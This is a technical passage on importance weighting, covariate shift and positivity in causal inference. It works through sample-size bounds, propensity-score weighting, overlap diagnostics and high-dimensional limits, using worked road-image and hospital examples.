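In another pair of examples from the paper, importance weighting succeeds completely on one task and fails completely on the other, although the same data is available in both. The paper writes the region widths in terms of a small number ε, set here to 0.1. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 for inputs below 0.7, 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for inputs above 0.9. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers are again thresholds.

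Without weights, the best cutoff is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of training inputs above 0.9, whereas a cutoff of 1 misclassifies the 20% between 0.7 and 0.9. So ordinary training produces a classifier that predicts 0 for every deployment input. The weights are 10 above 0.9 and zero elsewhere, so weighted training uses only the inputs above 0.9. Those are all labeled 1, so the cutoff moves to 1 and the classifier predicts 1 for every deployment input.

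| True deployment labels | Error after ordinary training | Error after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

The unlabelled deployment inputs cannot show which row applies. But in this simple form, the second row breaks covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in training and 0 in deployment. A user of importance weighting could fairly object that the method has no guarantee without covariate shift.

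Ben-David and colleagues fix this in a proof by placing the alternating points from the earlier example in the range above 0.9. Training uses every second point there and deployment uses the others, so the two sets share no points and covariate shift holds whichever label the deployment points have. The exact density ratio is zero at every training point, so exact importance weighting is useless. But the paper discusses another reweighting method, which matches the shares of inputs in intervals instead of the density at each point. That method would still put its weight on the training points above 0.9, and would be right or wrong for the same reason as before.

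In each task, some threshold does well on both training and deployment data. A threshold of 1 has 20% training error and no deployment error when the deployment labels are 1, and a threshold of 0.7 has 10% training error and no deployment error when they are 0. A smaller ε makes the training errors arbitrarily small. So the learner can know that a good shared classifier exists without being able to tell which one it is.

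With exact weights and common support, covariate shift is what makes the identity hold, so Ben-David and colleagues go too far, as a comment on importance weighting in general, when they call it "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". Their examples leave out common support for simplicity, and they point out that giving each missing point a tiny training probability would restore it without changing the behaviour they describe. If that probability were small enough, a sample of any fixed size would almost certainly still miss those points. But the deployment risk would now be identified, and one could eventually learn it from a large enough sample.

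### The weight ratio

A stronger condition than common support excludes these tiny probabilities. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study what it buys, and Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives the definitions and full proofs. The *weight ratio* is the smallest value of

(training probability of a set) / (deployment probability of the same set)

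over all sets with positive deployment probability. When each possible input has its own probability, it is enough to check the inputs one at a time. The ratio is the importance weight turned upside down, so a weight ratio of 1/2 means that no importance weight exceeds 2.

For the road images, the ratio is 2 for day, 2/3 for dusk and 0 for night, so the weight ratio is 0. The weight ratio is 0 whenever the uncovered share is positive. It can also be 0 under common support if the importance weights are unbounded.

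Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, lists guarantees that need the ratio to be bounded away from zero. If covariate shift holds and the pointwise weight ratio is C, then every classifier satisfies

deployment error ≤ (training error) / C,

because no input is more than 1/C times as common in deployment as in training. A classifier with a training error of 1% and a weight ratio of 1/2 has a deployment error of at most 2%. So if the developer knows a sufficiently simple class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the training distribution, labelled training data alone are enough to learn the deployment task. When C is 0, the bound says nothing. It also says little when the labels are noisy, since a training error that cannot fall below 10% gives no useful bound if C is 0.1.

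A guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example, also has C in a denominator. It requires a positive ratio only over boxes, not at single points, but it also assumes that labels seldom change between nearby inputs. Urner recommends these coarser ratios because a pointwise ratio is unrealistic and cannot be verified from finite samples. But coarse sets can hide a gap in the training data. If the brightness readings merged dusk and night, the dark group would have a ratio of 1/3, and the assumption about nearby labels would have to hold for the missing night images.

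### Large samples can be necessary even without a gap

Ben-David and Urner's main result is negative, and it holds even when the weight ratio is at least 1/2, so that training covers all deployment inputs. In their construction, training inputs are uniform over a large finite set, and deployment inputs are uniform over an unknown half of it. All inputs in that half share one label, and the rest have the opposite label. The learner only has to decide whether the deployment label is always 0 or always 1, which it could do with a single labelled deployment example.

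Without that example, the learner has to find an input that appears both in the labelled training sample and in the unlabelled deployment sample. This is the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once the number of people approaches the square root of the number of days. Urner proves that for an error tolerance of 10% and a failure probability of 15%, the two samples together must contain at least about

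√(0.69 × number of possible inputs)

examples. For a million possible inputs this is about 830. For images of just 100 black or white pixels, which have 2^100 possible values, it is about 9 × 10^14.

Smoothness helps less than one might expect, because Urner's bound still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If inputs lie in a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and inputs with different labels are always at least 1/9 apart, the bound is about 8 billion examples.

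Ben-David and Urner's problem differs from the road-image example, where the weights are known but the night labels are missing. In their problem, the deployment label is identified, so enough data would reveal it. A learner with exact weights could solve the problem almost at once, because only training inputs from the deployment half have positive weight, and the label on any one of them is the answer. The hard part is estimating the weights. Unlabelled deployment inputs help a lot with this, and Ben-David and Urner describe settings where these inputs can make up most of the large sample, while the number of labelled examples stays close to what ordinary learning needs.

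### Are the worst cases too unnatural to matter?

World B is unrealistic. Its classifier is wrong about every night image, so the developer could turn it into a perfect pedestrian detector for those images by reversing its answers. On real streets, whether a pedestrian is present does not depend on what a classifier predicts. The example of alternating points on a line is no more realistic.

Assuming less extreme night error rates lowers the bound, but not to zero. Suppose the developer considers any night error rate between 10% and 50% possible. The risk then lies between 0.08 and 0.20, so any estimator has a worst-case error of at least 0.06. Narrowing the range to between 15% and 25% lowers the bound to 0.015, but the day and dusk images cannot justify ruling out the other rates without some assumption linking those images to night.

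Dong and colleagues object to worst-case analysis because it gives hard but rare cases too much influence. They instead assume that the two input distributions and the labelling rule are drawn from a known prior distribution, and they judge a learner by its average error. The best learner updates this prior on the data and predicts the most probable label for each input. With infinite data, the update eliminates every labelling rule that disagrees with the labels on the training support. The remaining rules keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them, given the two input distributions.

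That update doesn't change the relative probabilities of worlds A and B. If the developer starts with 80% for A and 20% for B, those are still the probabilities after a billion day and dusk images. The expected risk is then 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11, where the 0.2 is the developer's prior probability of B. A richer prior can make better use of the data. For example, if the developer believes that classifiers with high error at dusk usually have even higher error at night, a high dusk error raises the estimate for night, but that link between dusk and night is also part of the prior.

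Researchers can also choose between worlds by preferring the simplest explanation, and this often works well. McCormick calls simplicity "itself an identifying assumption" and asks those who rely on it to say what they mean by simple, which alternatives would remain possible without it, and what evidence could prove the choice wrong. In Fang and colleagues' four-square experiment, the simplest boundary was right in only one of the two versions.

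The impossibility theorems therefore show that some assumption about the uncovered inputs is necessary. A sensible assumption may still support a useful interval for the risk or even a prediction. Ben-David and colleagues ask for assumptions that a domain expert can judge, that mathematicians can state precisely, and that are strong enough to guarantee a result. For the road images, covariate shift meets the first two requirements but not the third, because it gives no information about how well the classifier recognises a pedestrian in the dark.

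## The positivity assumption in causal inference

Medical researchers also lack data they need when they estimate a drug's effect from hospital records in which doctors never gave the drug to some kinds of patient. The *positivity* assumption, also called overlap, rules this out by requiring that every kind of patient have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. Statisticians have worked with positivity since at least 1983, and many of their results carry over to importance weights.

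### Potential outcomes and the propensity score

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, define two responses for each patient, one with treatment and one without. Statisticians now call these *potential outcomes* and write them Y(1) and Y(0), respectively. Each patient either receives the treatment or does not, so the records contain only one of the two. The *average treatment effect* is the population mean of Y(1) minus the population mean of Y(0).

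Write T = 1 for a treated patient, T = 0 for an untreated one, and x for the recorded features, such as age and kidney function. The *propensity score* e(x) is the probability that a patient with features x receives the treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin call treatment assignment *strongly ignorable* when

(Y(1), Y(0)) is independent of T given x, and 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x.

The independence condition, *unconfoundedness*, means that among patients with the same recorded features, who gets the drug is unrelated to how they would respond. It fails if doctors favour patients who look robust and the doctors do not record that impression. The inequality is positivity. A randomised trial satisfies both conditions by design, because chance decides who gets the drug and every patient could get either treatment.

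Rosenbaum and Rubin use both conditions in a short argument. They imagine drawing a value of x at random from the whole population, finding one treated and one untreated patient with that value, and subtracting the untreated patient's outcome from the treated patient's. Under unconfoundedness, and if one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the average of many such differences is the average treatment effect. If e(x) is zero for some x, no treated patient has that value, so the difference cannot be computed.

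### The treated patients as a training set

The average treatment effect is a difference between two means, and estimating each one is an importance-weighting problem. One is the mean of Y(1), the outcome a patient would have if given the drug, over the whole population. The records show Y(1) only for treated patients, whose features x may differ from those of the population. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, point out that this is covariate shift. The treated patients are the training set and the whole population is the deployment set. Under unconfoundedness, the distribution of Y(1) given x is the same in both, so only the distribution of x differs.

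Write p(x) for the density of x in the population and π for the overall treatment rate. By Bayes' rule, the density among the treated is

p(x | T = 1) = e(x) · p(x) / π,

so the importance weight is

w(x) = p(x) / p(x | T = 1) = π / e(x).

For patients who exist in the population, the weight is infinite exactly where the propensity score is zero. In a study of n patients, the weighted average over the treated is

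(1/n) · (sum of Y / e(x) over treated patients),

because the treatment rate π cancels when the analyst estimates it by the treated fraction of the sample. Statisticians call this *inverse-propensity weighting*.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients who could take a drug that can harm the kidneys. In the invented numbers below, the treated patients are split in the same proportions as the road images used for training.

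| | Healthy kidneys | Mild kidney disease | Severe kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Treated patients | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Propensity score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | undefined |
| Complications among the treated | 12 (5%) | 6 (10%) | unknown |

Inverse-propensity weighting counts the 12 complications as 12/0.6 = 20 and the other 6 as 6/0.2 = 30, for a total of 50 in 1,000 patients, or 5%. Like the 5% estimate for the road images, this is wrong because it leaves out a group, here the 300 patients with severe kidney disease.

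The two fields' terms match as follows when the target is the mean outcome under treatment for everyone.

| Importance weighting | Causal inference |
|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | Treated patients and their outcomes |
| Deployment inputs | Features of the whole population |
| Label distribution given the input stays fixed | Unconfoundedness |
| Importance weight q(x)/p(x) | Inverse-propensity weight, times the treatment rate |
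| Common support | Positivity |
| Uncovered share | Share of patients with a propensity score of zero |

When we estimate the mean outcome without the drug, the untreated patients are the training set and the weight is (1 − π)/(1 − e(x)), where π is the share of patients treated and e(x) is the propensity score. This weight is infinite at any x where everyone gets the drug, so Rosenbaum and Rubin require the propensity score to be below 1 as well as above 0.

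Lei and Candès's method can produce an infinite weight, which the road-image calculation never did. For each new patient, the method uses the weight at that patient's features to build an interval meant to contain the patient's Y(1). When the weight is infinite, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. With exact weights, the intervals have their guaranteed average coverage even without common support, but the interval for a patient with severe kidney disease would be infinite and so give no information about Y(1).

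### Choosing an effect that the records can support

The parallel with machine learning stops at the choice of target. The road-image developer has to accept whatever images the customer's cameras produce, but a causal analyst can sometimes study a different effect or a different treatment rule, one for which the necessary outcomes exist. (Analysts can also drop the patients who lack counterparts, which is called trimming and changes the population.)

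The most common alternative is the *average effect on the treated*, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) among patients who took the drug. The records contain these patients' outcomes with the drug, and untreated patients with the same features can be used to estimate their outcomes without it. The propensity score must therefore be below 1 wherever there are treated patients, but it may be zero elsewhere.

In the hospital example, suppose that 10% of untreated patients with healthy kidneys have complications, as do 20% of those with mild disease. Without the drug, the 300 treated patients would have had 24 + 12 = 36 complications. They had 18, so the drug lowered their complication rate by 6 percentage points. The calculation leaves out the patients with severe disease because none of them took the drug.

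In weighting terms, the untreated patients are now the training set and the treated patients are the deployment set. The weight is

[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · [(1 − π) / π],

which comes to 3.5 for healthy kidneys, about 0.58 for mild disease and 0 for severe disease. Training is wider than deployment, which is harmless. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) uses the same kind of density ratio to move between any two groups in studies with several treatments, and assumes absolute continuity from one group to the other.

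The effect on the untreated needs the opposite condition, a propensity score above zero wherever there are untreated patients. The hospital's records fail it, because all 300 patients with severe disease are untreated. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, write the average effect on everyone as

π × (effect on the treated) + (1 − π) × (effect on the untreated),

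so it needs both conditions.

Lei and Candès report a common argument for preferring the effect on the treated, that withdrawing a treatment is often more realistic than giving it to people who do not have it. This argument applies to a hospital deciding whether to withdraw the drug, but a hospital would learn nothing from the 6-point figure about whether to offer the drug to patients with severe kidney disease.

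### Positivity for policies that shift a dose

Many treatments are amounts rather than yes-or-no choices. If exposure to a pesticide varies continuously, the probability that someone's exposure is exactly 15 units is zero. Estimating what would happen if everyone's exposure were exactly 15 units therefore presents the same problem as the camera locked at 10 milliseconds.

A *modified treatment policy* changes each person's own exposure according to a rule, such as cutting it by 20%, so it doesn't require everyone to have a chance of receiving every possible dose. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching positivity condition, which is that among people with the same features x, the distribution of exposures after the policy must be absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution before it. This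 means the policy may produce only exposures that people with those features could already have had.

Suppose that exposures among workers of a certain age and job are spread evenly between 10 and 20 units. A 20% cut would spread them evenly between 8 and 16. The uncovered share in this group is then 25%, because a quarter of the new exposures fall below 10, where the data contain no comparable worker. The weight is 1.25 for the 60% of recorded exposures between 10 and 16 and zero for the rest. The average weight is therefore 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75, which again falls short of 1 by the uncovered share.

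Mixtures of treatments make positivity harder to satisfy. Farmers may spray two pesticides together, so a policy that cuts only one would create a combination that nobody has experienced, even though each amount is common on its own. In Koo and colleagues' study of pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers, five of seven pesticide classes had a correlation above 0.8 with another class.

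An analyst can change the policy to satisfy positivity, for instance by cutting exposure only when the reduced value stays within the observed range. In the example, workers with exposures below 12.5 would keep their old exposure. Koo and colleagues accept this when the new policy is scientifically meaningful but object that it changes the quantity being estimated. A regulator who plans to cut everyone's exposure by 20% still has no estimate for the least exposed workers.

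### Keeping the question without positivity

If the analyst keeps the original question, something has to stand in for the missing outcomes. Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, prove how strong that something has to be. Their analyst begins with two lists, one of the treatment rules considered possible and one of the joint distributions of features and outcomes considered possible. An explanation of the data combines an entry from each list. For a potential outcome such as Y(1), the theorem asks whether two explanations can

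- give the same distribution of features,
- give the same records for treated patients, and
- give different mean outcomes.

The average treatment effect is identified if and only if no two explanations that could belong to a real study meet all of these conditions. Worlds A and B in the road-image example are a pair that does. The treatment rules may depend on the outcome as well as on the features, so the theorem also covers confounded studies.

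Positivity cannot be dropped when the outcome distributions are unrestricted. By the same two-worlds argument, if one kind of patient has no chance of treatment, moving some probability from one value of Y(1) to another for those patients alone changes the mean of Y(1) but not the records. (The published proof changes a density at two points, which moves the mean only if those points have positive probability, as they do when patient types and outcomes are discrete.) Cai and colleagues think the result was already well known but could not find it stated explicitly, and they credit Rubin with recognising in 1977 that weak overlap calls for additional prior assumptions. They also prove that unconfoundedness cannot be relaxed when positivity holds and the outcome distributions are unrestricted.

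The theorem gives the same condition for the effect on the treated, even though that effect needs only one-sided positivity (a propensity score below 1). This is because the lists treat Y(1) and Y(0) alike, so a list that allows a score of 0 for some patients also allows a score of 1. In a particular study where the score is known to stay below 1, the effect on the treated can still be identified when the effect on everyone cannot.

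Restricting which outcome distributions are allowed can make up for missing overlap. Suppose unconfoundedness holds everywhere but positivity is guaranteed only on some region of the feature space with at least a given volume. Cai and colleagues prove that the average effect is identified exactly when no two allowed distributions with the same feature distribution agree on a region of that size but have different overall means. This condition holds if the mean outcome is a polynomial function of the features, because a polynomial's values on any region of positive volume determine it everywhere.

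In a *regression discontinuity design*, a fixed rule decides who gets the treatment. For instance, a college might give a scholarship to every applicant who scores above a cutoff. The propensity score is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, so positivity fails for every applicant. Researchers usually estimate only the effect near the cutoff, where applicants on the two sides are similar. If the mean outcomes with and without the scholarship are both polynomials in the score, the effect on all applicants is also identified. However, no one below the cutoff receives the scholarship, so the data cannot confirm that the polynomial for scholarship holders applies there.

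Small errors in the covered region can also grow outside it. For a related family, in which the logarithm of the density is a polynomial of degree k, Cai and colleagues bound the overall error by the error on the covered region times a factor that includes (1/c)^(k+1). Here c is the fraction of a unit cube that is covered. If a tenth of the cube is covered and k = 3, this term alone is 10,000. The bound is for the worst case, and the error in a real problem may be much smaller.

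### Structural and practical violations

A *structural violation* occurs when a group can never receive the treatment. In a *practical violation*, members of the group could receive it, but few or none of them do in the sample. Other authors call these deterministic and random violations, or deterministic and stochastic violations.

Biology causes some structural violations. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy, and calls the causal effect undefined for them. The road-image example is different, because the classifier does have an error rate at night. Rules cause other structural violations. An applicant below the scholarship cutoff could have received the money under another rule, so the effect exists even though the data contain nothing about it. The same is true of patients with severe kidney disease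 at a hospital that forbids them a drug, and somebody might reasonably want to know whether the ban is right.

Practical violations occur when a sample has too few treated or untreated people with the same features. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes a study of whether attending religious services every week makes people give more to charity. The analysis has to compare people who had the same attendance at the start. Few people who do not already attend weekly start doing so within a year, so the treated group may be too small to be useful. Rosenbaum and Rubin had already observed that unless the features take only a few values, most exact combinations in a sample will be all treated or all untreated. They concluded that estimating propensity scores requires some modelling, which means using information from similar patients.

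The distinction matters because a larger sample can fix only practical violations. Suppose that instead of never giving the drug to patients with severe kidney disease, doctors give it to one in a thousand of them. These patients then make up about 0.1% of treated patients but still 30% of the population. A sample of 1,000 treated patients contains none of them with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

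If the sample does contain one, that patient has a weight of 0.3/0.001 = 300.

A single weight of that size can dominate the estimate. If 40% of patients with severe disease would have complications on the drug, the true population rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 17%. Ignoring noise in the other two groups, the weighted estimate is about 5% if the sample has no complication in a patient with severe disease (about a 67% chance), about 35% if it has one (about a 27% chance), and about 65% if it has two. The estimates average 17% over many samples, but no single sample of this size gives an estimate close to that. With 10,000 treated patients, the chance of sampling nobody with severe disease drops to about 1 in 22,000, and each complication in that group moves the estimate by 3 percentage points instead of 30.

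*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls random non-positivity the only identifying assumption that data can verify. An analyst can see that a sample has no treated patients from a group, but the sample looks the same whether doctors treat one in a thousand of that group or none, and the analyst may need to read the prescribing guidelines to find out which. Koo and colleagues take a similar view from the modelling side. Under both kinds of violation, a fitted model will return an estimate for the missing group, and the analyst has to work out how much of it came from the data.

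### Strict positivity and the variance bound

Because rare treatment causes so much trouble, many theorems assume *strict positivity*, which keeps the propensity score a fixed distance from both ends. For some constant η between 0 and 0.5,

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

for all x, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. The importance weight π/e(x) can then never exceed π/η. Ben-David and Urner's requirement that the weight ratio be bounded away from zero is the one-sided version, since the ratio here is the smallest value of e(x)/π.

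The *semiparametric efficiency bound* puts a price on low propensity scores. It is the smallest large-sample variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve without assuming a particular formula for the outcomes. D'Amour and colleagues discuss it for the average treatment effect. For n patients, it is V/n, where V is the population average of

var(Y(1) | x) / e(x) + var(Y(0) | x) / (1 − e(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)².

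Here τ(x) is the average effect for patients with features x, and τ is the average effect for everyone. The propensity score is in the denominator because a group that seldom receives the drug has few treated outcomes, which makes the estimate of the whole group's average outcome under treatment noisier.

In the hospital example, suppose that 40% of patients with severe disease have complications whether or not they get the drug. If doctors treat one in a thousand of the severe patients, V is about 72.4, and 72 of that comes from the treated outcomes in this group. A standard error of 1 percentage point would require about 724,000 patients. If doctors treated a fifth of the group, V would be about 0.77, and about 7,700 patients would be enough.

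Strict positivity is a strong assumption even with a single feature. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a feature follows a bell curve in both the treated and untreated groups, strict positivity holds only when the two curves are identical. For example, if the groups are equally large and treated patients average 60 years of age and untreated patients 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the propensity score is about 3% at age 20. It would approach zero if age could decrease without limit.

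The estimate can still be useful in this age example. The average of 1/e(x) is about 2.9, compared with 2 in a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, because the very low scores belong to ages that hardly ever occur. V therefore stays finite. Strict positivity is needed for a guarantee that covers every distribution the assumptions allow, including those with much of the population near the extremes. D'Amour and colleagues add that stronger assumptions about the outcomes can allow efficient estimation with weaker overlap.

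### Identified but slow to estimate

At the usual rate of convergence, an estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, show that positivity alone does not guarantee this rate. Sometimes an effect is identified only because a few patients have arbitrarily small propensity scores, and the estimate then depends on outcomes that almost never appear in a sample. The average treatment effect under unconfoundedness is one of their two main examples. They call this problem *irregular identification*. The term refers to cases where the efficiency bound is infinite, as *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (2017) explains.

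How slowly the estimate converges depends on how much of the population has a propensity score near zero. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the propensity score falls to zero as x does. Every patient with x above 0 has some chance of treatment, so the mean outcome under treatment is identified in each row below. The last column gives the typical error of inverse-propensity weighting with exact scores, provided that outcomes near x = 0 are not all zero.

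| Propensity score | Average of 1/e(x) | Typical error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 2 | 1/√n |
| x | infinite | √(log n / n) |
| x² | infinite | 1/n^(1/3) |

With a score of √x, the weights are unbounded but the error still shrinks at the usual rate. With x², halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four, and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as much instead of a hundred. The difference comes from patients with scores near zero. When the score is x², 10% of the population has a score below 0.01, compared with 1% when the score is x.

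Khan and Tamer warn that the slower convergence rates can lead to numerical instability and large standard errors. *Stable Probability Weighting* (2023) notes that the distribution of the inverse-propensity estimate may not approach a bell curve, and that its limit can be lopsided with heavy tails. The standard 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes a bell curve. In such cases it may contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time, even in a very large study where every patient had some chance of each treatment.

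## Detecting missing coverage and the role of input features

The road-image developer knows that night is missing because every image is labeled with its lighting condition. Most datasets have no label for the kind of input that is missing, so a developer has to look for gaps by comparing the training and deployment inputs as a whole. The available checks find many gaps but can't rule out others, and their results depend on which features describe the inputs.

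### The average weight when the weights are estimates

With exact weights, the average weight falls short of 1 by the uncovered share. Estimated weights can average 1 whatever is missing. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of training and deployment images and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Suppose also that the classifier is *calibrated*, so that of the images to which it gives a 60% probability of coming from deployment, 60% do. If a training images and b deployment images receive the same score, each of those training images gets a weight of b/a, and together their weights add up to b. Summing over all the scores gives

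average weight = 1 − (share of deployment images whose score no training image has).

A calibrated classifier gives such images a score of exactly 100%. The average therefore falls below 1 only if the classifier has already identified some deployment images with complete certainty. If it is never certain, the average is exactly 1, as happened with the coarse brightness readings that merged dusk with night.

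A very flexible classifier can err in the opposite direction by memorising the pooled images. It then separates every deployment image from the training images and produces an average weight of 0, even if the two distributions are identical. Developers should therefore compute the weights on images that they did not use to fit the classifier.

### Telling training inputs from deployment inputs

The same classifier's accuracy is a more direct check. If the two distributions are identical and the samples are equal in size, no classifier can beat 50% on average. For 1,000 road images from each source, the best rule labels day images as training and dusk and night images as deployment. It correctly classifies 800 + 300 + 300 = 1,400 of the 2,000 images, or 70%.

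Low accuracy can limit the size of a gap. A rule that assigns every uncovered input to deployment and everything else to training has an accuracy of (1 + uncovered share)/2, and the best rule does at least as well, so

uncovered share ≤ 2 × (best possible accuracy) − 1.

For the road images, the uncovered share is 30%, which is within the limit of 40%. An accuracy of 52% would mean that the uncovered share is at most 4%, but only if no other classifier could do better, and a developer who gets 52% may have a weak classifier.

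High accuracy shows that training and deployment inputs differ, but not that any deployment inputs are missing from training. If one training image in a thousand showed night, the best rule would still be right about 70% of the time, but the weight for night would be 300 instead of undefined. Counting the night images in the training set is slightly more informative. When none of 1,000 training images shows night, the 95% upper confidence limit for night's share of the training distribution is about 0.3%, because 0.997^1000 is about 5%. The developer can conclude that night is either absent from the training distribution or has a weight of at least about 100.

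Causal analysts face the same problem with propensity scores, e(x), and often check for it only by plotting the estimated scores. Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, warn that such informal checks can mislead. They propose an *O-value*, an upper confidence bound on the smallest value of e(x) or 1 − e(x) in the population. If a 95% O-value is 0.02, the analyst can reject the claim that all propensity scores lie between 0.05 and 0.95.

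To compute an O-value, the analyst fits a propensity model on half the data and uses it to score the patients in the other half. The more the scores of treated and untreated patients differ, the lower the O-value. A bad propensity model makes the bound less informative but still valid, because if strict positivity holds for the full set of features, it also holds for any summary of them. For example, if every patient's true propensity score is between 0.1 and 0.9, so is the average for any group of patients. The method assumes only that the patients are independent draws from one population.

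Lei and colleagues applied the O-value to a well-known study of 185 people in a US job-training programme. With controls from a randomised trial, the O-value was 0.483, which gives no sign of trouble. With 2,490 controls from a household survey it was 0.018, and with 15,992 from another survey it was 0.003. Part of this drop is automatic, because the smallest propensity score cannot exceed the overall treatment rate, which is 6.9% in the first survey comparison and 1.1% in the second. But both O-values are about a quarter of these rates, so some survey respondents were much less likely than average to be trainees.

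A small O-value is evidence against overlap, but a large one does not prove overlap. An ordinary test of whether two samples come from the same distribution is even less suitable, because it tests whether the propensity score is the same for everyone. With a large sample, it will reject that hypothesis over differences that weighting could easily correct.

Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Testing Limited Overlap*, propose a test that presumes limited overlap is a problem unless the data indicate otherwise. The test needs only a few extreme propensity scores. Rejecting the null hypothesis indicates that limited overlap is mild or absent and that standard estimators should behave well. However, no test on a finite sample can rule out a very small group with a propensity score of exactly zero.

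### Distances and one-class detectors

A developer can also check deployment images one at a time. A *one-class detector* learns a boundary around the training inputs and flags anything outside it (Fang and colleagues use one as part of their method). A simpler check measures the distance from each deployment image to the nearest training image. Two photographs rarely match pixel for pixel, so both checks need a rule for how close a deployment image must be to the training data to count as covered. That rule depends on the *representation*, the list of numbers that describes each input.

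Suppose the representation consists of an image's brightness, from 0 to 1, and the number of cars in it. A night image with brightness 0.1 is 0.2 away from its nearest training image, a dusk image with brightness 0.3, and both have four cars. A day image with twelve cars is 1 away from its nearest training image, which is equally bright but has eleven, so the day image looks more unusual than the night one. If the developer records brightness from 0 to 255 instead, the night image looks more unusual, because it is now 51 away while the day image is still 1 away.

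Extra features can also hide a gap in coverage. With p independent features of variance 1, two images of the same kind are typically about √(2p) apart. If one of them instead comes from a kind missing from the training data, and that kind differs by 3 standard deviations in a single feature, the typical distance is √(2p + 9). With one feature, this is 3.3 instead of 1.4. With 10,000 features, it is 141.45 instead of 141.42, and this difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the variation in distance from pair to pair, which is about 1 if the features are normally distributed.

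Even in a good representation, a deployment point close to a training point may have a different label. In Ben-David and colleagues' example, training and deployment points alternate along a line. Each deployment point is closer to a training point than the training points are to each other, but their labels may be opposite.

### How strict positivity limits the differences between groups

D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict positivity becomes much more demanding as the number of features grows. They assume that every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η. By Bayes' rule, the density of the features among treated patients, divided by their density among untreated patients, then lies between

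b_min = [(1 − π)/π] · [η/(1 − η)] and b_max = [(1 − π)/π] · [(1 − η)/η],

where π is the overall treatment rate.

Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the lists of feature means in the treated and untreated groups. Write λ₁ and λ₀ for the largest eigenvalues of the two groups' covariance matrices. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance of any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights add up to 1. Theorem 1 states that the straight-line distance between the two lists of means satisfies

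‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ ≤ the smaller of √(λ₀ · B₀) and √(λ₁ · B₁),

with B₀ = (1 − b_min)(b_max − 1) and B₁ = (1 − 1/b_max)(1/b_min − 1).

Corollary 1 divides this limit by √p. The result is a limit on the average absolute difference in means across the p features.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from the density ratio, which averages 1 among untreated patients and stays between b_min and b_max. Its variance is therefore at most B₀, which it reaches when the ratio takes only the two extreme values. For any number g computed from the features, the difference between its two group means equals the covariance of g with the density ratio among the untreated. That covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of g times √B₀. The theorem follows by choosing g to measure position along the line that joins the two lists of means.

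Suppose the groups are equally large and all propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Then b_min is 1/9, b_max is 9, and B₀ and B₁ are both about 7.11, so their square roots are about 2.67. If each feature has variance 1 in both groups, the limits on the average difference are as follows.

| Number of features | Independent features | Every pair has correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
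| 100 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 1.89 |

With 10,000 independent features, the groups can differ by only about a fortieth of a standard deviation per feature on average. Strong correlation between features mostly removes this limit because the largest eigenvalue then grows in proportion to the number of features. As features are added, the limit stays above zero only if, in each group, one weighted combination of the features accounts for at least a fixed share of the total variance. That share is about half when every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5.

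The limit shrinks because small differences in independent features add up. If two equally large groups of patients have means half a standard deviation apart on one normally distributed feature, the best classifier assigns 60% of patients to the correct group. With ten such features it assigns 79% correctly, and with 100, 99.4%.

Strict positivity also limits that accuracy directly. The best classifier picks the more likely group, so for a patient with features x it is right with probability equal to the larger of e(x) and 1 − e(x). If the scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, no classifier can exceed 90%, regardless of how many features it uses or how correlated they are. This is often the more useful limit for photographs, whose pixels are strongly correlated. If a classifier reaches 95% on a large held-out sample, some propensity scores lie outside that range.

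D'Amour and colleagues also express the restriction as a limit on information, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio. In the example, the divergence can be at most about 1.76, using natural logarithms. It is the sum of contributions from the features taken in order, each counting only information not already in the earlier features. None of the contributions can be negative. With 100 features, their average is at most 0.018.

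Importance weighting needs only a one-sided version of this condition. The weights are nonnegative and have a mean of 1, so if none exceeds W, their variance is at most W − 1. By the same argument, the mean of any feature can shift by at most √(W − 1) training standard deviations. With W = 10 and independent features, the average shift is at most 0.3 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000.

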